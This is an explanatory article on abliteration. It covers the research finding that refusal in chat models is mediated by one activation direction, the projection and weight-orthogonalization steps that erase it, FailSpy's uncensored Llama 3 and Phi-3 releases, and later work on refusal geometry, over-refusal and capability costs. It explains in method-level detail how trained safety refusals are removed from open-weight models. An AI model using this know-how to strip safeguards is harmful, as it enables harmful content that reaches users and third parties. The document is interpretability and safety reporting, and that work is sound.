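# FailSpy and the single refusal direction: how an interpretability finding became a tool for uncensoring open models

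## What Arditi and colleagues found about refusal

Abliteration is a technique for removing a chat model's refusals by editing its parameters directly, without further training. FailSpy, a pseudonymous developer, coined the word in 2024 while modifying Llama 3 and other models with a method that interpretability researchers had published a few weeks earlier. Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work inside. The researchers, led by Andy Arditi, studied how chat models come to refuse requests and found that, in every model they tried, refusal depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Erasing that direction made the model answer many harmful requests it had previously refused.

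The method needs access to a model's internals, so it applies to open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Before releasing a chat model, a developer normally puts it through safety fine-tuning, further training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A company that serves its model through a website can also add filters and ban users, but trained refusals are among the few safeguards that come with a downloaded model.

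Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer takes input from and adds to. The values in that list at a given layer are the token's activations. They are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to a concept. Researchers had already found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and other concepts, and had shown that shifting activations along them changes a model's output.

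### From a circuit to a direction

Arditi and Oscar Obeso, of ETH Zürich, first looked for a "refusal circuit", the components that carry a refusal from the input to the output. The usual way to find one is to copy activations from one run of the model into another and see which copies change the answer. In Llama-2 7B, they found a handful of attention heads this way, which are components that move information between tokens. Copying the output of six of these heads at one token position was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

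In a discussion of those early experiments, Arditi explained that the model still strongly refused a harmful request when the team silenced these heads or replaced their output with what they produce on a harmless request. The heads could trigger refusal, but so could other pathways. The team did get past refusal by averaging the signal these heads were writing and subtracting it, which suggested focusing on the shared signal rather than the individual components.

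Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, by then working under Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research training programme, posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on 27 April 2024. They proposed that many kinds of harmful request all lead to one intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones. A full paper with more careful measurements, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed on 17 June and appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year.

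The failure of the circuit search made some sense to the group in hindsight. Refusal develops mostly during fine-tuning, and other research had suggested that fine-tuning creates few new mechanisms. Instead, it seems to shift activations towards regions that existing mechanisms already respond to. In a reply under the post, the team described preliminary signs that models learn some feature for harmfulness before any safety fine-tuning, and that safety fine-tuning then connects refusal to that feature.

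### Finding the direction and erasing it

To find the direction, the researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and recorded the residual stream activations near the end of each prompt. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Averaging reduces the effect of details specific to any single request, so the difference mostly reflects what separates the two sets. This gave one candidate direction per layer, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on requests they had held back. This is the refusal direction, which controls whether the model refuses.

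The second half of that definition is an empirical claim, and the first half does not guarantee it. Two sets of prompts can differ on average in ways that have no effect on the model's behaviour. So the researchers intervened. Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction and leaves the rest alone. If x is the activation and r̂ is the direction, scaled to length one, the new activation is

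x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

The dot product r̂·x measures how far x extends along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, which the formula subtracts from x.

In a two-dimensional example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and x = (5, 0). The dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the part of x along r̂ is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it leaves x' = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r̂ because 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × (−2.4) = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. The operation removes one of two dimensions here but only one of thousands in a real model, which helps explain why so much else can survive.

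The researchers erased the refusal direction at every layer and every token so that it could not build up again later. They erased it instead of pushing activations the opposite way because harmless requests have almost no component along the direction, while harmful ones have a large positive component. Setting the component to zero therefore makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one in this respect. Subtracting a fixed amount can overshoot, and Arditi reported that the group's attempts at subtraction did not reliably bypass refusal while keeping the model coherent. He suggested, as a rough picture, that some features, such as sentiment, vary along a scale, while refusal behaves more like a switch.

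Weight orthogonalization makes the same change permanent by editing the model's parameters so that it can no longer write to the chosen direction, r̂. The residual stream is the sum of what the model's components write to it, so if none of them writes anything along r̂, the stream has no part along r̂ either. The effect is exactly the same as directional ablation, but the edited model needs no special handling when it runs. Arditi, who came up with this step, called it "just a nice trick" and a small leap from the ablation. That is a fair description for interpretability, but the step was the useful part for anyone who wanted to share a model with its refusals already removed.

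### What the measurements showed

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, once without modification and once with the direction ablated. They checked every answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and also ran it through Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The second check matters because an intervention can also stop refusals by breaking the model. Arditi pointed out that a model that only repeats the word "turtle" never refuses, but a safety classifier would count its output as harmless. Ablation lowered refusals across all the model families and sizes, and the answers that replaced them contained harmful content.

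The researchers also confirmed the opposite prediction: when they added the refusal direction to the activations on 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. In one example from the April post, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful. This result did not surprise the team, because earlier researchers had already induced refusals by adding a direction.

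The paper uses HarmBench, a standard benchmark, to compare the weight edit with other jailbreaks. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The results were less uniform here, and varied with the model and its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The edit succeeded on 79.2% of requests with Qwen 7B. With Llama-2 7B, it succeeded on 79.9% without the default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. That prompt tells the model at length to avoid harmful content. A plausible explanation is that the edit removed the model's trained tendency to refuse but left it able to follow a written instruction to behave safely.

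The edit did little damage on most tests of general ability. Llama-3 70B's scores changed by 0.4 points or less on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The model lost 2.3 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Arditi and colleagues also studied how the refusal direction responds to an older attack, the adversarial suffix. This is a string of text, often gibberish, that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a request. The suffix cannot change the direction's strength at the tokens of the harmful request, because these models read left to right and the suffix comes later. But at the last tokens of the prompt, just before the answer begins, the direction is much weaker than it is without the suffix, and weaker than with a random suffix of the same length. The suffix seems to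 block the signal from reaching the point where the model starts writing. Arditi and colleagues suggested that a monitor could check for the direction at the earlier tokens, where the suffix cannot hide it.

Arditi and colleagues described their method as an existence proof that such a direction can be found, and thought a better procedure might yield a cleaner one. They could not explain how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how the direction leads to the words of a refusal. They used "refusal direction" as a convenient label and did not claim to know what the direction represents, which might be harm, danger, or something people have no name for. They also left open whether larger models, or models trained differently, would work the same way.

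### The dispute over credit

The April post initially had no section on related work, which drew an objection almost at once. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, posted a message on behalf of Andy Zou, lead author of the 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*, which Hendrycks co-wrote. Zou wrote that section 6.2 of the paper "shows exactly this", and that a demonstration in its code repository had already jailbroken a model by adding a direction to its activations.

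Arditi replied that he had read section 6.2 closely before writing and that it contained a different result. In the first part, Zou's team extracted directions that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 90% accuracy, even when they added jailbreaks that stopped the model from refusing. This showed, as the team intended, that the directions tracked harmfulness and could not be what determined whether the model refused. In the second part, the team strengthened the harmfulness signal to make the model refuse more. Both parts used only one model, Vicuna 13B, and neither was about bypassing refusal. Arditi had not known about the demonstration in the repository, which covered one prompt on one model.

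Zou disagreed, replying that bypassing refusal only required reversing the sign of the direction, so inducing refusal and bypassing it both showed that one direction could mediate it. He called the omission "highly unusual" and wrote that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though he granted that the norms for a blog post are weaker. Others in the thread disputed the charge. One researcher, whose own published attempt to steer models out of refusing had damaged coherence too much to be useful, listed what she saw as new: erasing the direction at all layers, the small effect on coherence, the number of models, and the weight edit. Arthur Conmy, who knew all the post's authors, thought they had handled credit badly at first but then corrected this, and that the accusation of plagiarism was wrong.

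On 29 April Arditi apologised for the missing citations. The team added a related-work section covering *Representation Engineering* and other papers, and removed the post's citation instructions so that nobody would mistake it for a finished academic work. Arditi still denied that the two results were the same. Hendrycks wrote that a fair citation in the coming paper would settle the matter, and that the omission was not a big deal in a rough draft.

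Zou's team had a good claim to the component methods, extracting a direction from contrasting prompts and steering with it. But the sign-reversal argument is weaker than it looks, because Arditi said his group had tried roughly that and it had not worked consistently. A reliable bypass across 13 models was a new result.

### Whether refusal is one direction

The paper's title combines two claims that later research has separated. The first, that a single direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, has held up fairly well. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that ablating one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left refusals of benign requests at zero. The direction was much the same whatever task the harmful request involved. Later evidence goes against the second claim, that refusal has only one direction inside the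 model.

The most direct challenge to the single-direction finding came from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions using gradient descent, the optimization method that also trains neural networks, instead of subtracting averages. A direction had to suppress refusal when erased, induce it when added, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then searched for whole regions in which every direction met these requirements. These regions are cones, made up of all the mixtures of a few perpendicular basis directions that use no negative amounts. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger models seemed to support larger cones, possibly because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers per token in the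 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

Perpendicular directions could still reflect the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one direction, activations in later layers also lost some of their component along another direction perpendicular to it, because the layers in between mix the directions. So they set a stricter test, which they call representational independence, in which erasing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still controlled refusal, though each additional one was less effective. Erasing several together worked better than erasing one, as one would expect if they act through separate mechanisms. They note that they optimized every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

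Their search is also relevant to the "existence proof" caveat. Across seven models, erasing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by between 3.0 and 8.3 points. Erasing the optimized direction instead reduced that loss by 40% on average, so some of the damage in the original results probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety fine-tuning shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones that represent distinct features.

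Arditi's group left open what the direction represents, but later work has made this somewhat clearer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Each place yields its own direction, and adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests.

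To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The refusal direction therefore affects the model's response more than its assessment of harm. This fits the earlier finding in *Representation Engineering* that a harmfulness signal persists during jailbreaks. The signal also barely changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They did not run the same test on models with the refusal direction erased, but those models can probably still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

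Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. In a February 2026 paper, researchers compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that each kind had a geometrically distinct direction. Yet steering along any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off. The models refused more harmful requests but also more benign ones, until most of the steered models refused almost everything. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, which ranged from terse confusion to moral disapproval.

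Ablating a direction computed from a single kind of refusal made Gemma 2 comply with at most 14.1% of the harmful requests it had refused, while ablating one computed from all 11 kinds together made it comply with 81.1%. The researchers attribute both results to a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to particular styles and subjects. On this account, a single direction works when it captures enough of the core.

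The most recent study, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, limits the original claim. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed before adding more stops helping. In Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, they found that one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and that several different directions each worked about equally well. But five directions together were not enough to reliably control refusal in general, which they tested with cases such as a model instructed to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion.

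That result only partly explains why Llama-2 7B kept refusing under its system prompt. Wang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests specifically, which is closer to Llama-2's prompt, and erasing one direction still suppressed the refusals in both of their models. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the wording of the prompts or from how Meta trained Llama-2.

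## What FailSpy took from the research and what FailSpy added

FailSpy had none of that later work to draw on. The first FailSpy model appeared in early May 2024, nine days after the April post and six weeks before the full paper. On the model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, FailSpy credits a "preview paper/blog post" and encourages people to read it. The paper's fuller measurements of the edit's effects on a model came too late to inform any release with a known date.

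### The order of events

FailSpy's model cards have no dates, so the chronology depends partly on other people's records. The hosting company Featherless dates the first model, Kappa-3, to 6 May in its catalogue (*failspy/kappa-3-phi-abliterated*, 2024), which has similar entries for most of the later models. That date is consistent with an announcement by Private LLM (2024), a chat app maker that had added Kappa-3 to its app by 8 May.

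The code library has a firmer date, because the repository for FailSpy's *abliterator.py* (2024) records when FailSpy created it. MopeyMule, an experiment in changing a model's mood, can only be dated to no later than 13 June, when Maxime Labonne (2024) mentioned it in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*.

The date of the first 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is an estimate. FailSpy announced that model in the discussion *Ablation Code release*, together with a notebook (a document that mixes runnable code with explanation). The card for the 8-billion-parameter model links to the same notebook, so the larger model probably came out at about the same time or slightly earlier.

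| Date in 2024 | Event | Source of the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 April | Post on the refusal direction | Arditi and colleagues |
| 6 May | Kappa-3, an edited Phi-3 | Featherless |
| About 7 May | Llama 3 70B and the notebook | Estimate |
| 7 May | Llama 3 8B | Featherless |
| 9 May | Llama 3 8B, version 2 | Featherless |
| 19 May | Llama 3 70B, version 3 | Featherless |
| 20 May | Llama 3 8B, version 3 | Featherless |
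| 21 May | Code library | FailSpy |
| 28 May | Llama 3 70B, version 3.5 | Featherless |
| By 13 June | MopeyMule | Labonne |
| 17 June | Full paper | Arditi and colleagues |

Others tried the method on Llama 3 before FailSpy. HailJebus's collection *Ortho* includes an "Orthogonalized" Llama 3 8B from hjhj3168, last updated on 1 May, four days after the post. On 2 May, Undi95 (2024) described attempts on the 8B and 70B models using a script by another developer, wassname. The edit worked on some prompts, but Undi95 judged the models "not uncensored enough" and blamed the small number of example requests used to find the direction. Someone else in the same conversation had tried erasing the direction while the model ran, which also stopped only some refusals.

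These developers traded code with one another and with FailSpy. In *Ablation Code release*, wassname shared the script that Undi95 had tried, saying it was not as good as FailSpy's but needed half the memory. FailSpy then improved the notebook's memory handling. FailSpy also said that starting with Phi-3, a Microsoft model with only 3.8 billion parameters, was a cheap way to get the technique mostly working before renting a "beast machine for an hour" for the bigger models. When a user asked whether the code would work only on Phi, FailSpy replied that it would be as close to universal as possible, though it would need some adapting for other models.

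### Borrowed parts and additions

The science behind the early releases came from Arditi's group. In the *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, FailSpy credits the post for the method, claims no change to it, and describes the result as the original model "with the strongest refusal direction orthogonalized out". The post already contained the refusal direction, the procedure for finding it and the permanent weight edit, as well as the words "ablation" and "orthogonalization". According to Labonne, FailSpy also based the notebook on one the researchers had released.

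FailSpy coined the name "abliterated". On the card for version 3, of which Iambackup posted a copy as *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, FailSpy called it "a fun play-on-words" combining "ablate" and "obliterated". It was meant mainly to distinguish these models from "uncensored" fine-tunes, which a developer has trained further until they stop refusing. Fine-tuning can change a model's style and knowledge along with its refusals, so someone choosing between two "uncensored" models would want to know which method produced them. The word was in use by 8 May, when it appeared in Private LLM's announcement.

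"Abliteration" is less precise than the other names people used or proposed for the technique, but much easier to remember. Undi95 called it "Orthogonal Activation Steering". In the thread under the April post, Nora Belrose, who had worked on a related method for erasing concepts from models, objected to "orthogonalization" because it sounds like turning the weights into an orthogonal matrix, which is a different operation. Belrose suggested "LoRACS" (Low Rank Adaptation Concept Erasure), but Arditi preferred to keep "orthogonalization".

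FailSpy's other main addition was packaging. Researchers had shown that the edit worked and had published a demonstration. FailSpy released finished models that people could run without knowing about interpretability, and a notebook for those who wanted to edit their own models. The library followed two weeks after the notebook. It bundled the repetitive parts of the work so that users could compare candidate directions, try an edit temporarily and check how much it had changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests. FailSpy called it "exceedingly barebones" and "a glorified IPython notebook", and published it early hoping that others would help improve it.

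The library's test for refusal was simpler than the paper's. It looked for words that signal refusal or agreement, such as "cannot" and "Sure", and lacked the safety classifier that Arditi and colleagues used. Instead, the user could read sample answers to check that the model "hasn't completely derailed".

FailSpy changed the method over time but described the changes only in outline. Version 2 came out under the name of Cognitive Computations, a group that publishes fine-tuned open-weight models. In the *Model Card for Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v2*, FailSpy reports using more data "to better pinpoint the 'refusal direction'" and says the model answers more directly, without even disclaimers. This fits Undi95's experience that a direction found from very few examples did not work well enough.

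Version 3 used what FailSpy called "a refined methodology". FailSpy did not explain the refinement on the card, but it may have involved removing more than one direction. The first Llama 3 8B card mentions a single "direction", while the card that Iambackup copied mentions "the strongest refusal directions". The plural could equally be loose phrasing, but if FailSpy meant it literally, FailSpy anticipated the later finding that refusal has more than one direction. FailSpy was pleased with the result and thought it had "induced fewer hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), but gave no figures.

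Version 3.5 narrowed the edit to a single layer, according to Featherless, whereas the researchers had applied theirs throughout the model. The change was a smaller departure from the research than it sounds, because Arditi had already written under the April post that ablation mattered only in a limited range of layers. He said the group applied it everywhere because that was simpler to explain. FailSpy lists versions 3 and 3.5 on a profile page as the "latest gen" of the abliterated models.

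### FailSpy's claims and the measurements

The version 3 card contains the fullest statement of FailSpy's views. FailSpy gives two reasons why someone might choose ablation over fine-tuning. The first is that the edit is "much more surgical" and needs much less data. The second, which FailSpy considers more valuable, is that it keeps as much as possible of the original model's knowledge and training. Elsewhere on the card, FailSpy goes further and promises "no new or changed behaviour in any other respect from the original model".

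The claim about knowledge holds up well on ordinary benchmarks. Arditi and colleagues found little change on most tests, with TruthfulQA the main exception. FailSpy's own version 3 8B model also scored close to Meta's original. On the card for *Daredevil-8B-abliterated*, mlabonne (Labonne's username) lists averages across four groups of tests of 51.21 for FailSpy's model and 51.34 for Meta's. FailSpy's model scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, at 52.44 against 51.65, and its largest loss was about one point, on a set of exam questions. Differences this small could easily be noise.

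The promise that nothing else changes is harder to defend. Benchmarks cover only a small part of what a model does, and FailSpy's remark about fewer hallucinations implies that earlier versions had introduced some. FailSpy is more cautious elsewhere in the first model card, admitting to not having tested the model extensively.

The researchers also called the method "surgical." In the paper, Arditi and colleagues described directional ablation as more surgical than activation addition, which pushes activations a fixed distance along a direction. In the April thread, Arditi had called the intervention "pretty surgical" because it barely affected MMLU scores or the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Neither statement establishes FailSpy's claim that the edit is cleaner than careful fine-tuning.

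FailSpy had a stronger case on data and cost. Finding the refusal direction takes only example requests, not answers for the model to imitate, and the edit involves no training. Neel Nanda wrote in the April thread that the method could jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model in minutes. FailSpy's hour on a rented machine is consistent with that.

Nanda was more careful about whether this made the method better than fine-tuning. He thought a cheaper way to remove refusals was a real result, "albeit the opposite of useful", but wanted more benchmarking before saying confidently that the method was cheaper. He did not expect it to achieve anything that fine-tuning could not. He saw the clearest advantage where memory or computing power is scarce, because fine-tuning needs a lot of memory to work out how every trainable parameter should change. Another participant doubted that anyone who could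 use any available technique would choose this one.

Nanda later offered a counterexample. Simon Lermen, a co-author of earlier research on fine-tuning away the safety training of Llama models, had used the new method on Llama 3 70B to help create data for safety testing. He chose it even though he knew how to fine-tune, but he had Arditi's help. His choice is decent evidence that the method was convenient, but not much evidence about which technique leaves the better model.

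FailSpy's model cards warn that an edited model may still refuse, misunderstand a request or "lecture you about ethics/safety", and the paper's uneven HarmBench results support that warning. FailSpy also asked users to report any "quirks", to help people learn about the edit's side effects. The request treated the release openly as an experiment, but it left users to find problems that a developer might have tested for first.

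The model card for FailSpy's *kappa-3-phi-abliterated* needs a different kind of caution, because FailSpy wrote only the opening lines, which describe the model as Phi-3 with a "reduced ability to 'refuse'". The edited model generated the rest, including the name "B.A.S.E.D", praise for its own problem-solving and a claim that orthogonalization made it more efficient. Removing a direction from a model's weights gives no reason to expect faster answers. Some of the generated text seems to have passed into product descriptions, since both Featherless and Private LLM told their customers that Kappa-3 was "adept" at problem-solving.

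FailSpy presented refusal as undesirable. The version 3 card describes ablation as removing a model's tendency to behave in one "undesireable manner", in this case "refusing user requests". It does not distinguish between refusing a dangerous request and mistakenly refusing a harmless one. The edit could not easily have removed only the mistaken refusals, because it weakens refusal in general.

FailSpy does not discuss misuse in the cards for Kappa-3, the first Llama 3 8B model, version 2 or version 3, and does not say who should use the models, which uses are off limits or what harm they might do. At least one other developer who applied the post to Llama 3 8B that spring added a notice that the model was purely for alignment research and disclaimed liability for its use. The cards do not show whether FailSpy was indifferent, believed the risk was small or had some other reason for leaving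 misuse out.

### Geminified and MopeyMule

FailSpy was interested in more than refusal. On the version 3 card, FailSpy proposed "augmentation", the inverse of ablation, as a way to build in behaviour that would otherwise take a long system prompt. Two experimental models used this idea.

The first was a joke with a technical point. After the abliterated models, FailSpy made their "polar opposite", *Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct-abliterated-v3-geminified*. FailSpy took the name from a Reddit user's comment and wrote that the model should behave like "certain rhymes-with-Shmemini models", meaning Google's Gemini, apparently as a dig at how readily it refuses. The model card is undated, but like the version 3 card it mentions a "refined library coming soon", so FailSpy probably wrote it around 20 May. The card doesn't explain the edit in detail, but the obvious method would be to strengthen the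 refusal direction.

MopeyMule departed further from the original research. People had asked FailSpy whether the technique could remove a model's relentless positivity, or work in reverse. FailSpy ran a set of harmless prompts through Llama 3 8B twice, once without a system prompt and once with one that told the model to be grumpy. FailSpy compared the two sets of activations to find a direction for grumpiness, then amplified it in the weights. The resulting model was gloomy without being told to be. When a user asked how the Moon got where it is, it replied that it did not know, and added, "I'm just a big rock too".

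FailSpy's two runs used the same requests and differed only in the instruction about tone. In that respect the comparison was cleaner than the one behind the refusal direction, which used harmful and harmless requests. Those requests differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them, so a direction found by comparing them can reflect both. But FailSpy's model also became vague and unhelpful. FailSpy treated that as part of the joke and said the model was a demonstration, not meant for real use.

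FailSpy suggested thinking of the method as writing a prompt directly into a model's weights, either to make the model follow it or to steer the model away from it. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a model can interpret a written prompt according to the situation, while a weight edit changes the same direction whatever the user asks. The broader idea was not new. When someone asked under the April post which other behaviours the technique could reach, Nanda pointed to earlier work that had steered models' truthfulness and their tendency to flatter users. FailSpy added a permanent version that anyone could talk to.

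### Whether abliteration includes preference training

A later comment under the April post, apparently by Nanda, describes abliteration as a "mild variant" of the researchers' method with some preference training added. "Mild variant" is fair, and even overstates FailSpy's changes in the earliest models, which FailSpy presented as the published method applied to a new model. The later versions used more data and eventually a narrower edit, but they still removed refusal directions from the weights.

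The preference training came from Labonne, who abliterated a different model, found that its scores had dropped, and trained it further on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. FailSpy does not mention this step on the model cards. On the version 3 card, FailSpy suggests that orthogonalization and fine-tuning might work well together, in either order, but says "I haven't really gotten around to exploring" the combination and invites others to try it. People may have confused abliteration with the extra training because Labonne teaches both in a single walkthrough, though Labonne presents the training as a repair made after abliteration is complete.

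## How the method spread and what it costs a model

Labonne's walkthrough, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, also shows how the method reached hobbyists. It appeared on 13 June 2024, less than seven weeks after the researchers demonstrated the method. Labonne writes that the code comes from FailSpy's notebook, which was based on the researchers' own, and claims little credit beyond simplifying FailSpy's version so that readers could follow it.

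All three versions relied on TransformerLens, a library that researchers use to record and alter a model's activations while it runs. Nanda created the library with Joseph Bloom. Arditi's group ran its own experiments without it and used it in the demonstration only to keep the code simple. When readers of the April post tried to repeat the Llama 3 results, they found that the library did not yet support that model, and Nanda and Conmy pointed them to a new release that did. Because FailSpy's later tool depends on TransformerLens, it can edit only the models that the library supports.

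### Why people took it up

Abliteration is quick and requires no training or harmful answers. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four abliteration tools. The fastest took about two minutes per model, while Heretic, which automatically searches for the best version of the edit, took about 45 minutes.

In a retrospective on the paper, Nanda guessed that the method spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people made good libraries and tutorials. He did not name FailSpy or Labonne, but they fit that description.

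A comment under the April post cited more than 2,000 models with "abliterated" in their names. Nanda's retrospective gave a figure of about 5,000, three of them with over 100,000 downloads each. These counts are a poor measure of how many separate edits people have made, because people who repackage a model usually keep the word in its name.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of uncensored models. The company searched the main hosting site for open-weight models and found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers. These figures cover every way of removing refusals, including fine-tuning. A language model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its accuracy. About a fifth of the originals had no information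 about the technique used.

Most of the growth came long after FailSpy's releases. 10a Labs found that developers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until Heretic appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Developers used Heretic to make 54% of the new originals in early 2026. The number of people and groups making such models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. FailSpy named the technique and made its first well-known models, but automation seems to have done more to increase the number of uncensored models.

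### What the edit does to a model's abilities

Arditi and colleagues had found little change on most benchmarks. A commenter under the April post ran the first informal outside check, but it revealed almost nothing about the edit because the commenter had compressed the original Llama 3 8B more heavily than the edited version. The edited model predicted ordinary text slightly better than the original, but another participant pointed out that compression degrades Llama 3 8B unusually badly.

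Labonne reported worse results in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* for Daredevil-8B, a blend of existing Llama 3 models. After the edit, the model scored lower on every benchmark Labonne ran. Preference training then recovered most of the loss, though not on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Labonne suspected that the training data contained too little mathematics. The training also took nearly seven hours on six GPUs, which removed much of the method's advantage of needing little compute.

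Young compared the tools more systematically, on 16 chat models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Heretic worked on all 16. DECCP worked on 11 and ErisForge on nine, although Young did not try either on every model. FailSpy's tool worked on only five: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two Gemma models. TransformerLens did not support ten of the others, and the last, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer.

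Young published no benchmark scores for FailSpy's tool, so the study cannot show whether it damages models more or less than its rivals. For the other three tools, Young compared scores before and after the edit on three models. Scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by less than one point on average with each tool. Mathematics varied much more:

| Model | Original GSM8K score (%) | Change with Heretic (points) | Change with DECCP (points) | Change with ErisForge (points) |
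| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89 | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
| Average | | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

The Yi model accounts for most of Heretic's average loss. Without Yi, the average would be 2.3 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the Yi result is clearly real, the DeepSeek result is borderline and the rest could be noise.

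Young suggests that mathematical reasoning and refusal may share some of the same mechanisms. If so, it is odd that DECCP and ErisForge left Yi's mathematics intact. They may have removed less refusal, and a tool that barely changes a model will preserve its scores. Young reports refusal rates after editing only for Heretic, so the table can't show which of the three tools is best.

Heretic's losses may have been larger than those in the original paper for several reasons. Arditi and colleagues rejected any candidate direction that changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests too much, then removed the chosen direction in the same way throughout the model. Heretic varies the strength of the edit between layers, and Young ran it once per model on its default settings. The very small changes described earlier were for Llama-3 70B, while the three models Young benchmarked had only 7 to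 9 billion parameters. Young also accepted an arithmetic answer only if it matched the expected one in a strict format, so an edit that changed how Yi lays out its answers could look like a loss of ability.

The usual check for damage may not catch such losses. Toolmakers rely on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They compare the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to harmless prompts before and after the edit. In Young's data, Heretic shifted DeepSeek least of the three models, by 0.043, yet DeepSeek lost 4.5 points in mathematics. Mistral shifted most, by 0.317, and lost almost nothing. First-token probabilities may be a poor measure of damage to calculations that run over many lines.

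Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, again found that a small first-token shift did not guarantee a small loss of ability, this time in newer and mostly larger models. Young mainly set out to test a toolmaker's claim that removing a direction works less and less well on recent models. The claim held for some model families but not others.

Losses also depend on the task. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model edited with Heretic on specialised military tasks. After an edit that still left the model refusing 49% of the requests used in tuning, its score on a combat-medicine test hardly changed, but its score on another test, apparently about the C-130 transport aircraft, fell by 16.2%. The researchers suspected that their tasks were too far removed from Heretic's example prompts for anyone to interpret the changes.

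### The persistent loss on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA was the main exception in the original paper, and later tests have found larger losses on it. In *What does abliteration actually cost* (2026), a blogger examined an edited Qwen3.5 27B with about 216,000 downloads to see what an ordinary user gets from an abliterated model. The edited model scored more than five points below the original on TruthfulQA. Its publisher had called the edit "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation" because it used a single direction chosen by rule of thumb, without testing whether that direction was a good one.

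The blogger bet that this crudeness caused about three quarters of the loss, and tested this in *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* (2026) by editing the same model with the original paper's selection procedure. On one version of TruthfulQA, the unedited model scored 58.4%, the crude edit 51.3% and the careful edit 52.2%, so careful selection recovered only about an eighth of the loss. But it removed refusals better. Of 39 harmful requests, the unedited model refused 35, the crude edit seven and the careful edit none.

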